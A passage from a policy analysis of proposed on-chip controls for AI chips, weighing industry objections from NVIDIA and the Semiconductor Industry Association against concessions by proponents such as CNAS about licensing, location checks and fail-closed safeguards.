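NVIDIA had a strong commercial reason to take this position, because it wanted to reassure foreign customers and mandatory controls could reduce its sales. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), NVIDIA's chief security officer wrote the statement after a Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips. This commercial motive doesn't make the statement's technical points wrong.

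NVIDIA's warning about single points of failure is reasonable for a system with one signing key, and Petrie's distributed blocks do not remove that problem. But in its statement, NVIDIA treats secret backdoors and openly required license checks as nearly the same thing. A law could make a license check known to every buyer, which would answer the objection about secrecy but not the one about consent. NVIDIA's preference for voluntary software is also less clear now that it requires some cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring as a condition of partnership.

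NVIDIA also appeals to defense in depth, which it describes as layering safeguards so that no single vulnerability can compromise a system or shut it down. Preventing compromise and preventing shutdown conflict when the safeguards fail closed, because each extra check can make unauthorised use harder but can also stop the chip if it fails.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (March 2026) makes a narrower objection. It opposes "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warns that costly, unproven features could damage trust in American chips. The association's members would have to build these features and might lose foreign customers. The association represents 99% of the US semiconductor industry by revenue, according to Isaacs (2025), its vice president of government affairs.

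Its point about testing is fair, but it applies more to some mechanisms than to others. The bill it opposed is about detecting diverted chips, not licensing or metering. A location check that only sends a report cannot shut down a chip by itself, so it poses less risk to availability than an off-switch, though it can still give false results. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also cites Clipper in arguing against the bill, and argues that some methods of locating chips are easy to fool.

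### What proponents concede

Proponents agree with part of this criticism. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that existing technology needs hardening before anyone relies on it against determined adversaries, because commercial versions are usually not designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. In its December 2024 working paper, CNAS added that rushed implementations could force acute trade-offs between security and usability. It contrasted Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate system software and helps deter theft.

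Apple's Secure Enclave shows that an added control can benefit a device's owner, and it is a fairer comparison for secure boot than Clipper is. It is less useful as evidence about licensing because it mainly protects the owner from thieves and malicious software, while a governance mechanism also has to resist the owner, who may have the chip in a private building for years.

Petrie also acknowledges that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat the firmware design. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that a chip disable itself if it cannot confirm that it is authorised because of an expired licence, tampering or an unauthorised move. It describes such firmware measures as a way to reduce smuggling, not as perfect security or a full replacement for export controls.

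Proponents have interests too. Petrie is assessing designs that Petrie invented, and CNAS has publicly recommended government support for on-chip mechanisms since 2024. Their concessions are therefore more convincing than their estimates of how well a finished system would work.

For a regulator, an imperfect license check can be better than none as long as other controls stay in place, but those controls may be relaxed. Petrie suggests that licensing could allow sales to customers whom export rules now exclude, and CNAS recommends offering manufacturers better access to export markets if they add security features. If a regulator permits exports because the chips have a mechanism that later fails, it will have less control than if it had kept the ban and left the chips unchanged.
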